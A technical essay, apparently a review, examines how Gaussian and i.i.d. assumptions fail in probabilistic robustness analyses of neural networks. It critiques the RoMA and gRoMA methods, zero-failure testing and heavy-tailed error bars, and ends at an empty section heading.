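# Gaussian and i.i.d. assumptions in robustness analyses of learned systems: where they fail and what can replace them

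## What a robustness analysis assumes about chance

A robustness analysis estimates how often, or how badly, a learned system fails when its inputs vary. The system is usually a neural network, a program whose parameters are fitted to example data. The variation may be sensor noise, unusual weather or changes made by an attacker. Engineers want such analyses most where an occasional failure can kill someone, as in cars and aircraft.

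Most of these analyses involve probability, and two assumptions about it are common. The first is that some quantity follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the bell curve fully determined by its mean and variance. The second is that the test cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and none influences another. Both assumptions simplify the mathematics, but they can be wrong without anyone noticing, because the resulting errors mostly affect rare events, which ordinary testing seldom produces.

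### Certificates with and without probability

A robustness certificate is a proved statement that a system's output stays acceptable for a stated set or distribution of inputs. The statement may hold with certainty or with a stated confidence, such as 99%. Regulators, however, use "certification" to mean a third party's written assurance that a product meets its requirements, as Tambon, Laberge and colleagues explain in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021). A robustness certificate could at most be one piece of evidence for that assurance.

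A worst-case certificate rules out failure everywhere in a set. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call a classifier f ε-robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x, and they explain the known way to prove this that takes the least computation. It uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the input by a distance d moves the vector of scores by at most L·d. For ordinary Euclidean distance, dividing the gap between the top two scores by √2·L gives a radius within which the label cannot change. With L = 1 and scores of 3.1 and 1.7, the radius is about 0.99. The guarantee does not depend on chance, so it holds even against an attacker who finds the most damaging change inside the radius. It covers only stability, so a network that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the ball. Exact verification also takes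 a lot of computation if the network was not built with a known L. Deciding whether any failure exists in the ball is NP-complete for the common ReLU networks, so most current verifiers sometimes return "unknown".

A probabilistic certificate allows some failures but bounds how often they occur. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that the network still gives the right label when the input is perturbed at random according to a stated noise distribution. If the damaging perturbations fill one millionth of the ball of allowed perturbations and the noise is uniform over that ball, the worst-case score is 0 and the probabilistic score is 0.999999. Both scores are correct, and which one matters depends on whether someone is searching for the damaging perturbations, since Brau and colleagues point out that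 perturbations an attacker can easily compute may rarely occur by chance.

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, distinguish verification from reliability estimation using the failure set, which contains all inputs on which a program misbehaves. Verification checks whether this set is empty, while reliability estimation measures its probability under the inputs that occur in use. Their example is a small safety monitor with a possible fault that only inputs of 50 or more can trigger. If the inputs follow a geometric distribution with parameter 0.1, so that each further step up is 10% less likely, inputs of 50 or more make up 0.57% of the total. The fault therefore affects at most that share of uses, however the program handles those inputs. A counterexample at 73 would prove that the fault is real but would not show how often it occurs.

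*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate but brittle and worst-case training as robust but conservative, and proposes robustness to most perturbations as a compromise. How cautious a guarantee is depends on its ambiguity set, the collection of all distributions it must cover. If the set contains only one distribution, such as Gaussian noise of a fixed size, the result is plain probabilistic robustness. Wang and colleagues take the lowest score over a larger set and prove that it lies between the plain probabilistic score and the worst-case score. If the set contains every distribution on the ball, the lowest score equals the worst-case score, because one of those distributions puts all its mass on the most damaging perturbation. However, their practical estimator searches only mixtures of Gaussians. The minimum over some distributions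 can't be lower than the minimum over all of them, so their estimate is more cautious than one from a single Gaussian but is not a proven lower bound.

### Four places where probability enters

When a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image, an analyst can treat the pixels, the network's output, the choice of test images, or the sequence of events on the road as random. Each is a separate assumption, so justifying one does not justify the others.

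*PROVEN* (2018), a probabilistic method for certifying neural networks, assumes that the noise in an input, such as an image's pixels, is either zero-mean Gaussian or bounded and independent. Under that assumption, it certifies much larger perturbations than the worst-case methods it extends. Wang and colleagues object that this literature uses Gaussian and uniform noise only as illustrations. The assessor is supposed to justify a noise distribution for each application, but often can't. Real noise may be greater in the dark parts of an image, and motion blur depends on how fast the object moves. This objection doesn't apply to randomized smoothing, because the defender adds the noise and so knows its distribution.

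The output has an error too. Suppose the distance errors have mean zero and a standard deviation of half a metre, and the car brakes too late if the network overestimates the gap by more than 3 metres, which is six standard deviations. An analyst who assumes the errors are normal can look up the probability of such an overestimate, but the network's training doesn't ensure that its errors are normal.

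Even worst-case certificates involve an assumption about chance when they are summarized over a test set. The usual measure, certified robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which it has a certificate of radius ε. Each certificate can be exact, but the share is still an estimate of a probability under a distribution of inputs that, in Brau and colleagues' account, researchers can reach only through a finite test set. If all the test images come from one sunny city, the estimate applies only to inputs like those. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, recommends that both the clean inputs and the perturbations reflect the operational profile, a software engineering term for the distribution of inputs in actual use.

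Finally, Zhao separates systems that respond to discrete demands, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, from those that run continuously, such as flight control. Probability of failure per demand suits the first kind, and failure rate per hour suits the second. Converting one measure to the other takes a further assumption about how failures are related over time. Suppose the distance network is badly wrong on one frame in a million, and the car's tracking software can tolerate up to two bad frames in a row. If frames were independent, three given frames would all be bad with probability 10⁻¹⁸. But low sun can spoil all three at once, and the probability is then close to one in a million.

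### Normal, light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution, the part far from its centre, is the part that matters for safety. A normal distribution has tails that shrink like exp(−x²/2), with x in standard deviations. A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails shrink at least that fast, light-tailed if they shrink at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy-tailed if they shrink more slowly than every exponential. Wierman's *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* formally defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0, the product e^(sx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows. Some authors reserve the term for distributions with infinite variance, which is a much stronger condition. The log-normal distribution, for example, is heavy-tailed in Wierman's sense although its variance and all its other moments are finite.

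Many heavy tails follow a power law, P(X > x) ≈ x^(−α), and the power α is the tail index. The smaller it is, the heavier the tail. For a pure power law the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. A few families come up throughout the subject:

- The Pareto distribution is the pure power law: P(X > x) = (x_min/x)^α for x above some minimum x_min. Raising the threshold tenfold always divides the probability by 10^α, wherever one starts.
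- The Student-t distribution looks like a bell curve but has power-law tails. Its one shape parameter, the degrees of freedom, is also its tail index, and as it grows the curve approaches the normal.
- The Cauchy distribution is the Student-t with 1 degree of freedom. It has no mean at all.
- Stable distributions are those for which a sum of independent copies has the same shape as a single copy, apart from shifting and rescaling. The normal and the Cauchy both belong. Every stable distribution other than the normal has a tail index below 2.

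The choice of distribution family can greatly change the estimated probability of a failure. The monitor with the fault above 50 has geometric inputs, which are light-tailed, with a mean of 10. If the fault were instead above 500, the probability of an input that large would be about 10⁻²³. Under a Pareto distribution with the same mean and a tail index of 1.5, it would be 5 × 10⁻⁴.

Light and heavy tails also differ in how a large total comes about. Wierman gives the example of fifty students with a combined height of about 300 feet and a combined 1,025,000 Instagram followers. The total height is probably unusually large because many of the students are a little taller than average, while the follower total is probably large because one student is a celebrity with about a million followers. Wierman calls the first pattern the conspiracy principle and the second the catastrophe principle.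 An engineer who has seen only light-tailed losses will look for many small causes, even though the next disaster may have a single enormous one.

Two distributions can look alike in the middle but differ in the tail. An example is a standard normal variable and a Student-t variable with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to have variance 1. The probability that the scaled Student-t variable exceeds u standard deviations is (1/π)·[arctan(1/u) − u/(1 + u²)], which is close to 0.21/u³ for large u.

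| Threshold (standard deviations above the mean) | Normal | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0069 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 6 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

At 2 standard deviations, the probability of exceedance is 2.3% under the normal and 2.0% under the Student-t. A thousand samples would contain about 23 exceedances or about 20, which is too close to tell the distributions apart. At 6 standard deviations, the Student-t probability is nearly a million times larger. Both distributions have the same finite variance, so checking the variance does not reveal the difference. Reducing the probability to 10⁻⁹ requires a margin of 6 standard deviations under the normal and roughly 600 under the Student-t.

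Machine-learning researchers call a dataset "long-tailed" when a few classes supply most of the examples and many classes supply only a handful each, such as thousands of pictures of cars but a dozen of horse-drawn carts. The term describes how often categories occur, whereas a heavy tail describes how large a numerical quantity can get. A network can do badly on rare classes even if all its errors are bounded, and it can produce heavy-tailed errors on a balanced dataset.

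### Dependence and hidden conditions

A Student-t variable is a normal variable whose variance is itself random and hidden. We can generate the unit-variance example above by drawing W from a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (the sum of three squared standard normals), then drawing X from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/W. The distribution of X is normal if W is known and Student-t if it is not.

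Real errors could plausibly arise this way. Suppose each test campaign of the distance network uses one camera with an unrecorded amount of dirt on its lens, and the dirt determines the variance of the errors. The standard deviation is then below 0.65 times its overall value in half of all campaigns, and more than three times its overall value in about one in a hundred. In those rare campaigns, an error of six overall standard deviations is less than two of the campaign's own standard deviations. Most errors in the far tail are ordinary for the high-variance campaigns that produce them.

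This is called partial observability, where a condition that affects failures is unrecorded or is invisible to the system or its analyst. Errors from a single campaign will usually pass a normality test, because the variance is fixed within a campaign and the errors there are normal. The heavy tail appears only when data from different campaigns are combined.

Errors within one campaign are not independent for someone who does not know whether the lens is dirty, because one large error makes a dirty lens, and therefore another large error, more likely. The errors are still exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when someone reorders them. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but the dirty lens shows that an exchangeable sequence need not be i.i.d. Some methods need only exchangeability, but even that fails if dirt builds up during the campaign, because late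 errors then differ in distribution from early ones and their order carries information.

When a hidden condition changes only the variance of a normal variable, the overall distribution is a mixture of normals. This mixture is exactly a Student-t if the inverse variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, and other distributions of the variance give other mixtures. With two regimes, clean and dirty, the far tail follows the wider normal, so it is light in the strict sense. At the thresholds an engineer cares about, however, the tail probability can still be orders of magnitude higher than a single fitted normal would give.

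### What testing alone can prove

Suppose a tester refuses to assume anything about tails and simply runs the system n times, counting failures. Let p be the true probability of failure. If the runs are i.i.d., the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Choose a small number δ and ask which values of p would make a clean record less likely than δ. Every p above ln(1/δ)/n does. So after n runs without a failure the tester can state, at confidence 1 − δ, that

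p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

The confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the tests would produce no failures less than a fraction δ of the time. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, and at 99% it is about 4.6. Certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence therefore takes about 4.6 billion tests with no failures.

This method is practical for modest targets. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the exact version, n = ln(δ)/ln(1 − p), to software that estimates the age of shop customers. At 95% confidence, it requires about 60 failure-free tests for a 5% failure rate, 600 for 0.5% and 1,500 for 0.2%. The protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain had a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian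 Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) states that 99% confidence in that target requires between 10⁴ and 10⁵ test demands, and the formula gives 46,000. The method becomes impractical at 10⁻⁹ failures per demand, where the same confidence requires 4.6 billion tests, or 146 years at one test per second. If the target were 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, it would require 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years on a single machine.

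The bound assumes nothing about the shape of any error distribution, but it does depend on how the tests are generated. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues treat their formula as a rule of thumb because it assumes that every test has the same chance of failing, which is not true of their tests. In their simulation, the age estimates have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 3 years, so a 17-year-old passes for over 25 about 0.4% of the time and a 12-year-old about 7 times in a million. If the tests are independent, the bound still holds for the average failure probability over the test set, p̄, because the chance of a clean record is at most (1 − p̄)ⁿ. But it does not show that the children who try to buy alcohol have the same mix of ages as the test set.

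Dependence between tests does more harm. If a tester replays each scene ten times through a deterministic program, the ten runs provide no more evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds cases where, after a few failures, an assessor who allows for correlation between tests has zero confidence that the software meets its reliability target, however many successful runs follow.

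One valid way to reduce the number of tests is to prove that some of the inputs are safe. In the monitor example, Ray and Thakkar use a logic solver to prove this for all inputs below 50, then sample only from the remaining 0.57%, where each run replaces 176 ordinary ones. This reduces 4.6 billion tests to about 26 million. But the 0.57% comes from the assumed input distribution, and the method works only when the program is simple enough for the solver to analyze.

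With a distributional assumption, a small test set can yield a very low estimate of the failure probability. In the distance network example, the errors have a standard deviation of half a metre and the danger threshold is 3 metres. A thousand test images are enough to estimate the standard deviation quite well, and a normal table then gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. Without the normal assumption, the same thousand images, with no failures among them, support an upper bound of 0.46% at 99% confidence. These figures differ by a factor of more than four million, entirely because of the assumed shape of the tail. If the errors instead followed a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the true failure rate would be 9.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the 0.46% bound but about a million times the normal figure. Even then, the thousand images would have had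 a 39% chance of containing no failures.

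## Reading rare failure rates off a fitted normal curve

*RoMA* (Robustness Measurement and Assessment; Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates failure rates for image classifiers much as the earlier calculation turned a thousand distance errors into a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. It perturbs an image at random, fits a normal curve to the network's confidence in wrong labels, and reads the probability of a confident mistake from the curve. This takes about a thousand samples instead of the billions that counting failures requires. Levy and Katz follow the example of aviation, where official guidance limits the most serious failures to a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation.

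### The method step by step

Levy and Katz are concerned with accidents, such as a scratched lens or a communication fault, and leave attackers aside. They therefore want the probability that a random perturbation causes a failure when no pixel changes by more than a chosen amount ε. They define a failure as a wrong label with confidence above a threshold, which is 60% in their experiments. Less confident mistakes don't count, because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low. For each image, the procedure is:

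1. Generate random perturbed copies of the image, usually 1,000, all within ε of the original.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest confidence that any wrong label receives.
3. Check whether these scores look normal, using the Anderson-Darling test.
4. If they don't, apply a Box-Cox transformation and test again. If they still don't, stop without an answer.
5. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores, work out how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the mean, and look up the probability in a normal table. If step 4 transformed the scores, transform the threshold in the same way.

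The Anderson-Darling test measures the gap between the data and the fitted curve with the statistic

A² = n ∫ (Fₙ(x) − F(x))² / [F(x)(1 − F(x))] dF(x),

where Fₙ(x) is the share of the n samples at or below x and F(x) is the share that the fitted normal predicts. The denominator is small at both ends, so gaps in the tails count for more than they do in most such tests. Levy and Katz treat the scores as normal if the p-value exceeds 0.15, meaning that truly normal data would produce a gap at least this large more than 15% of the time.

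The Box-Cox transformation replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln x if λ is 0. Values of λ below 1 shorten a long right tail. Standard software picks the λ that makes the data look most normal.

In their first example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 perturbed copies of one image and found wrong-label confidence scores with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. They put the threshold of 0.6 at 1.741 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a robustness score of 95.91%. (Their rounded figures give 1.71 and 95.7%.) This score is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts mistakes with confidence below 0.6 as acceptable. Confidences add up to 1, so the network outputs any wrong label with confidence above 0.5. With a mean of 0.499, that happens for about half of the copies, and most of these mistakes have confidence below 0.6.

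The normal curve was also unnecessary in this case. At a failure probability of 4.1%, 10,000 copies should contain about 409 failures, and counting them would give the rate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The paper's second example depends much more on the curve. After a transformation with λ = 0.534, the threshold lies 3.71 standard deviations above the mean and the robustness score is 99.98%, so 10,000 copies would contain only one or two failures.

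### How often the scores look normal

Levy and Katz criticize earlier methods for assuming without checking that scores are normal, and their own data support the criticism. They tested VGG16, a standard image network, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Before any transformation, the scores looked normal for only 1,282 of the images. With the Box-Cox transformation available, RoMA returned an answer for 82% of queries in an experiment that varied ε, and for 90.48% in one that fixed ε at 0.04.

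Most of the unanswered queries involved very small or very large ε. Levy and Katz argue that the middle range is more relevant, but the size of real disturbances depends on the camera and the weather, not on where the transformation works. An average of the scores also leaves out every image that got no answer, and those images may well differ from the rest.

The second normality test is easier to pass than the first, because the software has just chosen λ to make the same data look normal. Levy and Katz suggest that users can sometimes get around a failed query by taking more samples or evaluating other images. Taking more samples should make a real departure from normality easier to detect, so a pass on the second attempt is weak evidence. Evaluating other images doesn't help a user who needs a result for the original one.

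*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. When words were replaced with others of similar meaning, the confidence scores were normal for 81.60% of the 1,821 test sentences with one version and 75.07% with the other. When single characters were changed to simulate typing errors, the test rejected normality even after a Box-Cox transformation.

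### What a normality test can miss

The largest of 1,000 normal samples usually lies a little more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, while a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a threshold 6 standard deviations above it. The Anderson-Darling test compares the fitted curve with the samples, and usually few if any of them lie between 3 and 6, so the true shape of the tail there has almost no influence on the result. Passing the test means only that the samples contained too little evidence to reject normality. It does not guarantee that the scores are sound, although Levy and Katz write that it does.

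Even if the scores really are normal, the estimated failure probability has sampling error. With 1,000 samples and a threshold 6 standard deviations above the mean, the estimated distance from the mean to the threshold has a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations. This gives a 95% range for the failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁹. RoMA returns only the central estimate, although an analyst could easily add a margin for this error.

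A slight error in the distribution's shape distorts the estimate more. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so that the threshold of 0.6 is 6 standard deviations away, but follow a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom instead of a normal. The two curves are so similar that a normality test on 1,000 samples would usually pass. Yet the probability of exceeding the threshold is 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 400 times the normal figure. This gap arises even though confidence scores lie between 0 and 1, so all their moments are finite. Cutting the Student-t curve off at those limits would barely change the result.

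The error can be worse still when there is a second group of scores far from the first. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and it can behave quite differently in a region that random perturbations seldom reach. If such a region has probability 10⁻⁴ and the network fails throughout it, 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of an input will all miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The scores outside the region may be normally distributed, and RoMA could then report a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ when the true value is 10⁻⁴. With no failures in the same 1,000 copies, the zero-failure bound would give only an upper limit of 0.46%.

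If one of the copies lands in the region, the scores may still pass the test. A single score 6 standard deviations above the rest raises A² by only about 0.1, and the test rejects at the 0.15 level only once A² reaches a little below 0.6. RoMA would fit a normal curve to data that include a failure and could still report a failure probability far below one in a thousand. An analyst who looked at the raw scores would notice the problem immediately.

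The choice of perturbations may also make the scores look more normal than they would be in use. In their experiments, Levy and Katz draw perturbations uniformly from the allowed range, changing each pixel independently. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the sum of thousands of small independent effects tends towards a bell curve. But a scratch on a lens changes neighbouring pixels together, so the effects average out much less. Normal scores under pixel noise are therefore poor evidence of normal scores under scratches, which are among the disturbances Levy and Katz give as a reason for the method.

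### Agreement with exact counts

The best argument for RoMA is that its estimates have been close to the truth where they could be checked. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) describes Exact Count, an algorithm that computes the share of inputs that violate a safety property. It splits the input space repeatedly until a verifier can prove that each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe pieces. The problem is #P-complete, as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so the algorithm finishes only for very small networks.

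Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with Exact Count on synthetic networks that have two hidden layers of 32 units. Exact Count finished for six of them, which had two or five inputs:

| Inputs | Exact violation rate | RoMA estimate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.88% | 20.76% | −0.12 |
| 2 | 55.44% | 54.44% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 68.20% | 67.94% | −0.26 |
| 5 | 10.60% | 9.64% | −0.96 |
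| 5 | 50.33% | 50.48% | +0.15 |
| 5 | 95.35% | 95.41% | +0.06 |

They also ran Exact Count and RoMA on five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Exact Count hadn't finished after 24 hours, while RoMA took less than 16 minutes and estimated violation rates of 0.8% to 2.8%. These estimates all fall inside the 99% confidence intervals that *The #DNN-Verification Problem* obtained with an approximate counting method.

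Typing errors allowed another check of RoMA's estimates, because there are few enough single-character changes to test them all. From a sample of 500 sentences with 500 changes each, RoMA estimated the robustness of the two BERT versions at 94.44% and 93.94%. Testing every change gave 94.61% and 93.84%.

So RoMA is accurate for common failures, but this is little evidence that it is accurate for rare ones, because the violation rates in the exact comparison ran from about 10% to 95%. An error of one percentage point is small at those rates but ten million times as large as 10⁻⁹. Plain counting would also have done well, because with 10,000 random inputs the standard error of a counted failure rate is at most half a percentage point. The typing-error estimates were just as close even though the scores were not normal, so good agreement at these rates can't be evidence that the normal assumption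 holds in the tail.

A proper check would compare extrapolated probabilities with known, very small probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes this kind of comparison for outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to find. It compares two methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activations, including Gaussian Logit Difference, with two that sample the inputs most likely to produce the output.

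*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, explains how the other extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, can go wrong. The method splits each activation vector into a part that points towards the rare output and a remainder, then combines parts from different samples, so a thousand samples yield a million combinations. These combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent. The method first rescales the activations to remove correlations, but uncorrelated parts are certain to be independent only under stronger assumptions, such as that the activations are jointly normal. If the parts are dependent, the estimate can be biased.

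### From one image to many

RoMA's score covers only inputs near one image. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends it to a whole category by running RoMA on a sample of images and averaging the scores. They tested a Densenet image classifier on 100 images from each CIFAR-10 category. The average scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, but the airplane sample contained only pictures of the Airbus A320.

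Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability that such an average is far from the true value for its category. If n independent values all lie between a and b, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²), and the same bound holds for falling below it by more than t. They report that the probability of an error larger than 5 percentage points is below 0.16% for every category.

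Those low probabilities depend on a second normal assumption. A robustness score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For that range, 100 images and t = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound is exp(−0.5), or 61%, in each direction, so the two-sided bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. gRoMA uses a narrower range of five standard deviations on either side, on the grounds that a normal variable almost never falls outside it. But the scores of different images are unlikely to be normal. In Levy and Katz's results for VGG16, the cat images had a mean score of 97.1% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. A normal distribution with those values would give 37% of the images a score above 100%. The gRoMA paper cites the Anderson-Darling tests in *RoMA* as support, but those tests examined the confidence scores of perturbed copies of one image, not the robustness scores of different images.

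Even a valid Hoeffding bound would cover only the error from choosing 100 images out of many, not errors in the images' scores. If RoMA has missed a failure region around every cat image, adding more images will not reduce the resulting error in the average.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) used a verifier instead of fitted curves to study how robustness varies between images. For each image, they found the largest perturbation size at which the network provably keeps the correct label. They tested 12 conventionally trained networks that recognize handwritten digits, using up to 100 training images and 100 test images per network. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did not reject a log-normal distribution of these sizes for 11 of the 12 networks. An earlier study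 had described such distributions as normal for some networks.

Bosman and colleagues suggest that the fitted distribution could replace the compute-intensive evaluation of many inputs. That seems reasonable for typical images but much less so for the most fragile ones. Suppose the median safe perturbation is 0.05 and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.4. Under the log-normal, about 3 images in 100,000 have a safe perturbation below 0.01, compared with 2.5% under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. A sample of 100 images can rule out the normal in this case but is too small to confirm a log-normal tail at 3 in 100,000.

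Their data also show that the middle of a distribution can be a poor guide to its tail. On the training images, the network with the highest median had one of the lower minimums. At a perturbation size of 0.04, it was provably robust on 66% of its images, compared with 49% for another network. At 0.012, it was provably robust on 93%, compared with 100% for the other network.

The log-normal pattern did not carry over reliably to other networks. Most of the digit networks that Bosman and colleagues trained to resist attacks failed the test. For one traffic-sign network, the conventional version failed and both attack-resistant versions passed. The verifier often ran out of time or memory on the larger networks, so the measured distributions are uncertain. An analyst would have to check the distribution's shape again for every network and training method.

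### A proposal to certify systems at 10⁻⁹

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl proposed RoMA and gRoMA as the technical basis for regulating high-risk AI. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require evidence of safety but don't specify an acceptable failure rate. Under their scheme, a public authority would set a maximum failure probability and a range of disturbances. The developer would then run the two tools, and the system would pass if the upper bound on its failure probability was within the limit. Their example is an automatic braking system that must recognize pedestrians despite glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They describe the certification steps but report no measurements from such a system.

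Separating the choice of an acceptable risk from its measurement is sensible and would work with any sound way of measuring, but RoMA isn't a sound way to measure risks as small as 10⁻⁹. It estimates the probability of failure per perturbed image, while the limit is per hour. At 30 images a second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per image could mean up to about 10⁻⁴ per hour.

Levy and Perl's formal upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. They say that a developer can use it to calculate in advance how many samples a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99% confidence, but they don't do the calculation. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the required number is

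n = ln(1/δ)/(2t²) = ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸,

where δ is the permitted chance of error, 1%, and t is the precision, 10⁻⁹. At a million network runs per second, this would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure bound needs 4.6 billion runs for the same target, which is 500 million times fewer. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the outcomes, so it allows for a variance far larger than a rare failure can have. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative and warn that developers might have to abandon models that are in fact safe enough. At this precision, no model could pass within any realistic budget.

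Narrowing the range, as gRoMA does, lowers the number of samples needed. But for 100 images to be enough, the failure probabilities of all images in the category would have to lie within a band about 7 × 10⁻⁹ wide, and the analyst would have to know this beforehand. A single kind of pedestrian image with a failure probability of one in a million would invalidate the guarantee. In practice, any certificate at 10⁻⁹ from a feasible number of samples would get its precision from the fitted normal curve.

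Levy and Perl acknowledge that their method relies strictly on normal scores and call this the most critical threat to their framework. They also concede that the method will certify an unsafe system if random sampling misses a narrow but catastrophic failure region. Elsewhere they describe the normal assumption as reliable for image classifiers, which is more optimistic than the evidence allows. In the original experiments, the assumption held for fewer than 13% of images before transformation, and 10% to 18% of queries still went unanswered afterwards.

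They offer two fallbacks for systems whose scores fail the normality test. A developer can narrow the range of disturbances until the scores look normal, and mark the rest as uncertified. For a text system, the developer could test replacing words with similar words instead of testing typing errors. This is honest if users know what the certificate excludes, but they will still make typing errors. The certificate's coverage also then depends on which disturbances pass a statistical test, when it should depend on where the system will operate. Neither fallback helps when scores pass the test but still have a dangerous tail.

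Their other fallback is exact counting, which requires no assumption about the scores but quickly takes too much computation. A less demanding version computes upper and lower bounds on the failure probability and tightens them until they show whether it is acceptable. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) does this by dividing the input space into boxes and bounding the network's output on each one. These bounds may prove that all inputs in a box are safe or that all are unsafe. The method adds up the probabilities of the proven boxes and splits the undecided ones further. The true failure probability always lies between the total for the unsafe boxes and that total plus the probability of the undecided boxes.

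These limits hold for any output distribution. They account for even a rare failure region, because it stays in an undecided box until the verifier resolves it. The analyst needs access to the network's weights and must supply the input distribution. To certify a failure rate below 10⁻⁹, the verifier has to keep splitting boxes until the unsafe and undecided ones have a combined probability below that, which is realistic only for small networks with few inputs.

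## Averages and error bars under heavy tails

Most developers report an average, such as accuracy, loss or cost per failure, with an error bar, and never fit a curve to the tail of their test results. The error bar usually assumes that the average is normally distributed. This is much safer than assuming that individual results are, because an average of many values is often close to normal even when the values are not. The assumption can still fail, most seriously for averages of harm or loss.

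### What the usual error bars need

The central limit theorem applies to n independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ². As n grows, the distribution of √n·(average − μ) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², whatever the shape of the original distribution. Analysts therefore report the average plus or minus 1.96·s/√n as a 95% confidence interval, where s is the sample standard deviation. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of these intervals should contain μ.

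The central limit theorem describes what happens as the sample size n grows without limit, and it doesn't give a value of n at which the normal curve is close enough. Hoeffding's inequality, which gRoMA uses for its category averages, holds at every n but only for values with known bounds, which is a much stronger condition than finite variance.

Both results fail if, for example, the cost of a failure follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5 and a minimum of €1,000. The mean is then €3,000 and the variance is infinite. Costs above x times the minimum make up a share 1/√x of the mean. Among n failures, about one costs more than n^(2/3) times the minimum, so a share n^(−1/3) of the mean comes from costs so large that the sample contains only about one of them, and perhaps none. That share is 10% with 1,000 failures and 5% with 8,000. The typical error of the average shrinks at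 the same rate, so halving it takes eight times the data, compared with four times if the variance were finite.

A different estimator can't improve this rate much. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) show in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* that if an analyst knows only a bound on the average of |X − μ|^r, for some r between 1 and 2, then for any estimator there is a distribution on which its error shrinks no faster than n^(−(1−1/r)). The Pareto distribution above has finite moments of every order r below 1.5, and the exponent approaches −1/3 as r approaches 1.5. Standard software doesn't reveal this problem, because every sample has a finite standard deviation and therefore yields an error bar.

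Even when heavy-tailed data have finite variance, the distribution of their average becomes close to normal in the middle long before it does in the tails. The Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has finite variance, so the central limit theorem applies, and for 1,000 samples the 95% error bar is about right. But the probability that the average is too high by more than 6σ/√n is a few in 100,000, compared with 10⁻⁹ under the normal approximation. Nearly all of these large errors come from a single very large value, as in Wierman's catastrophe principle.

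### No error bar without a limit on the tail

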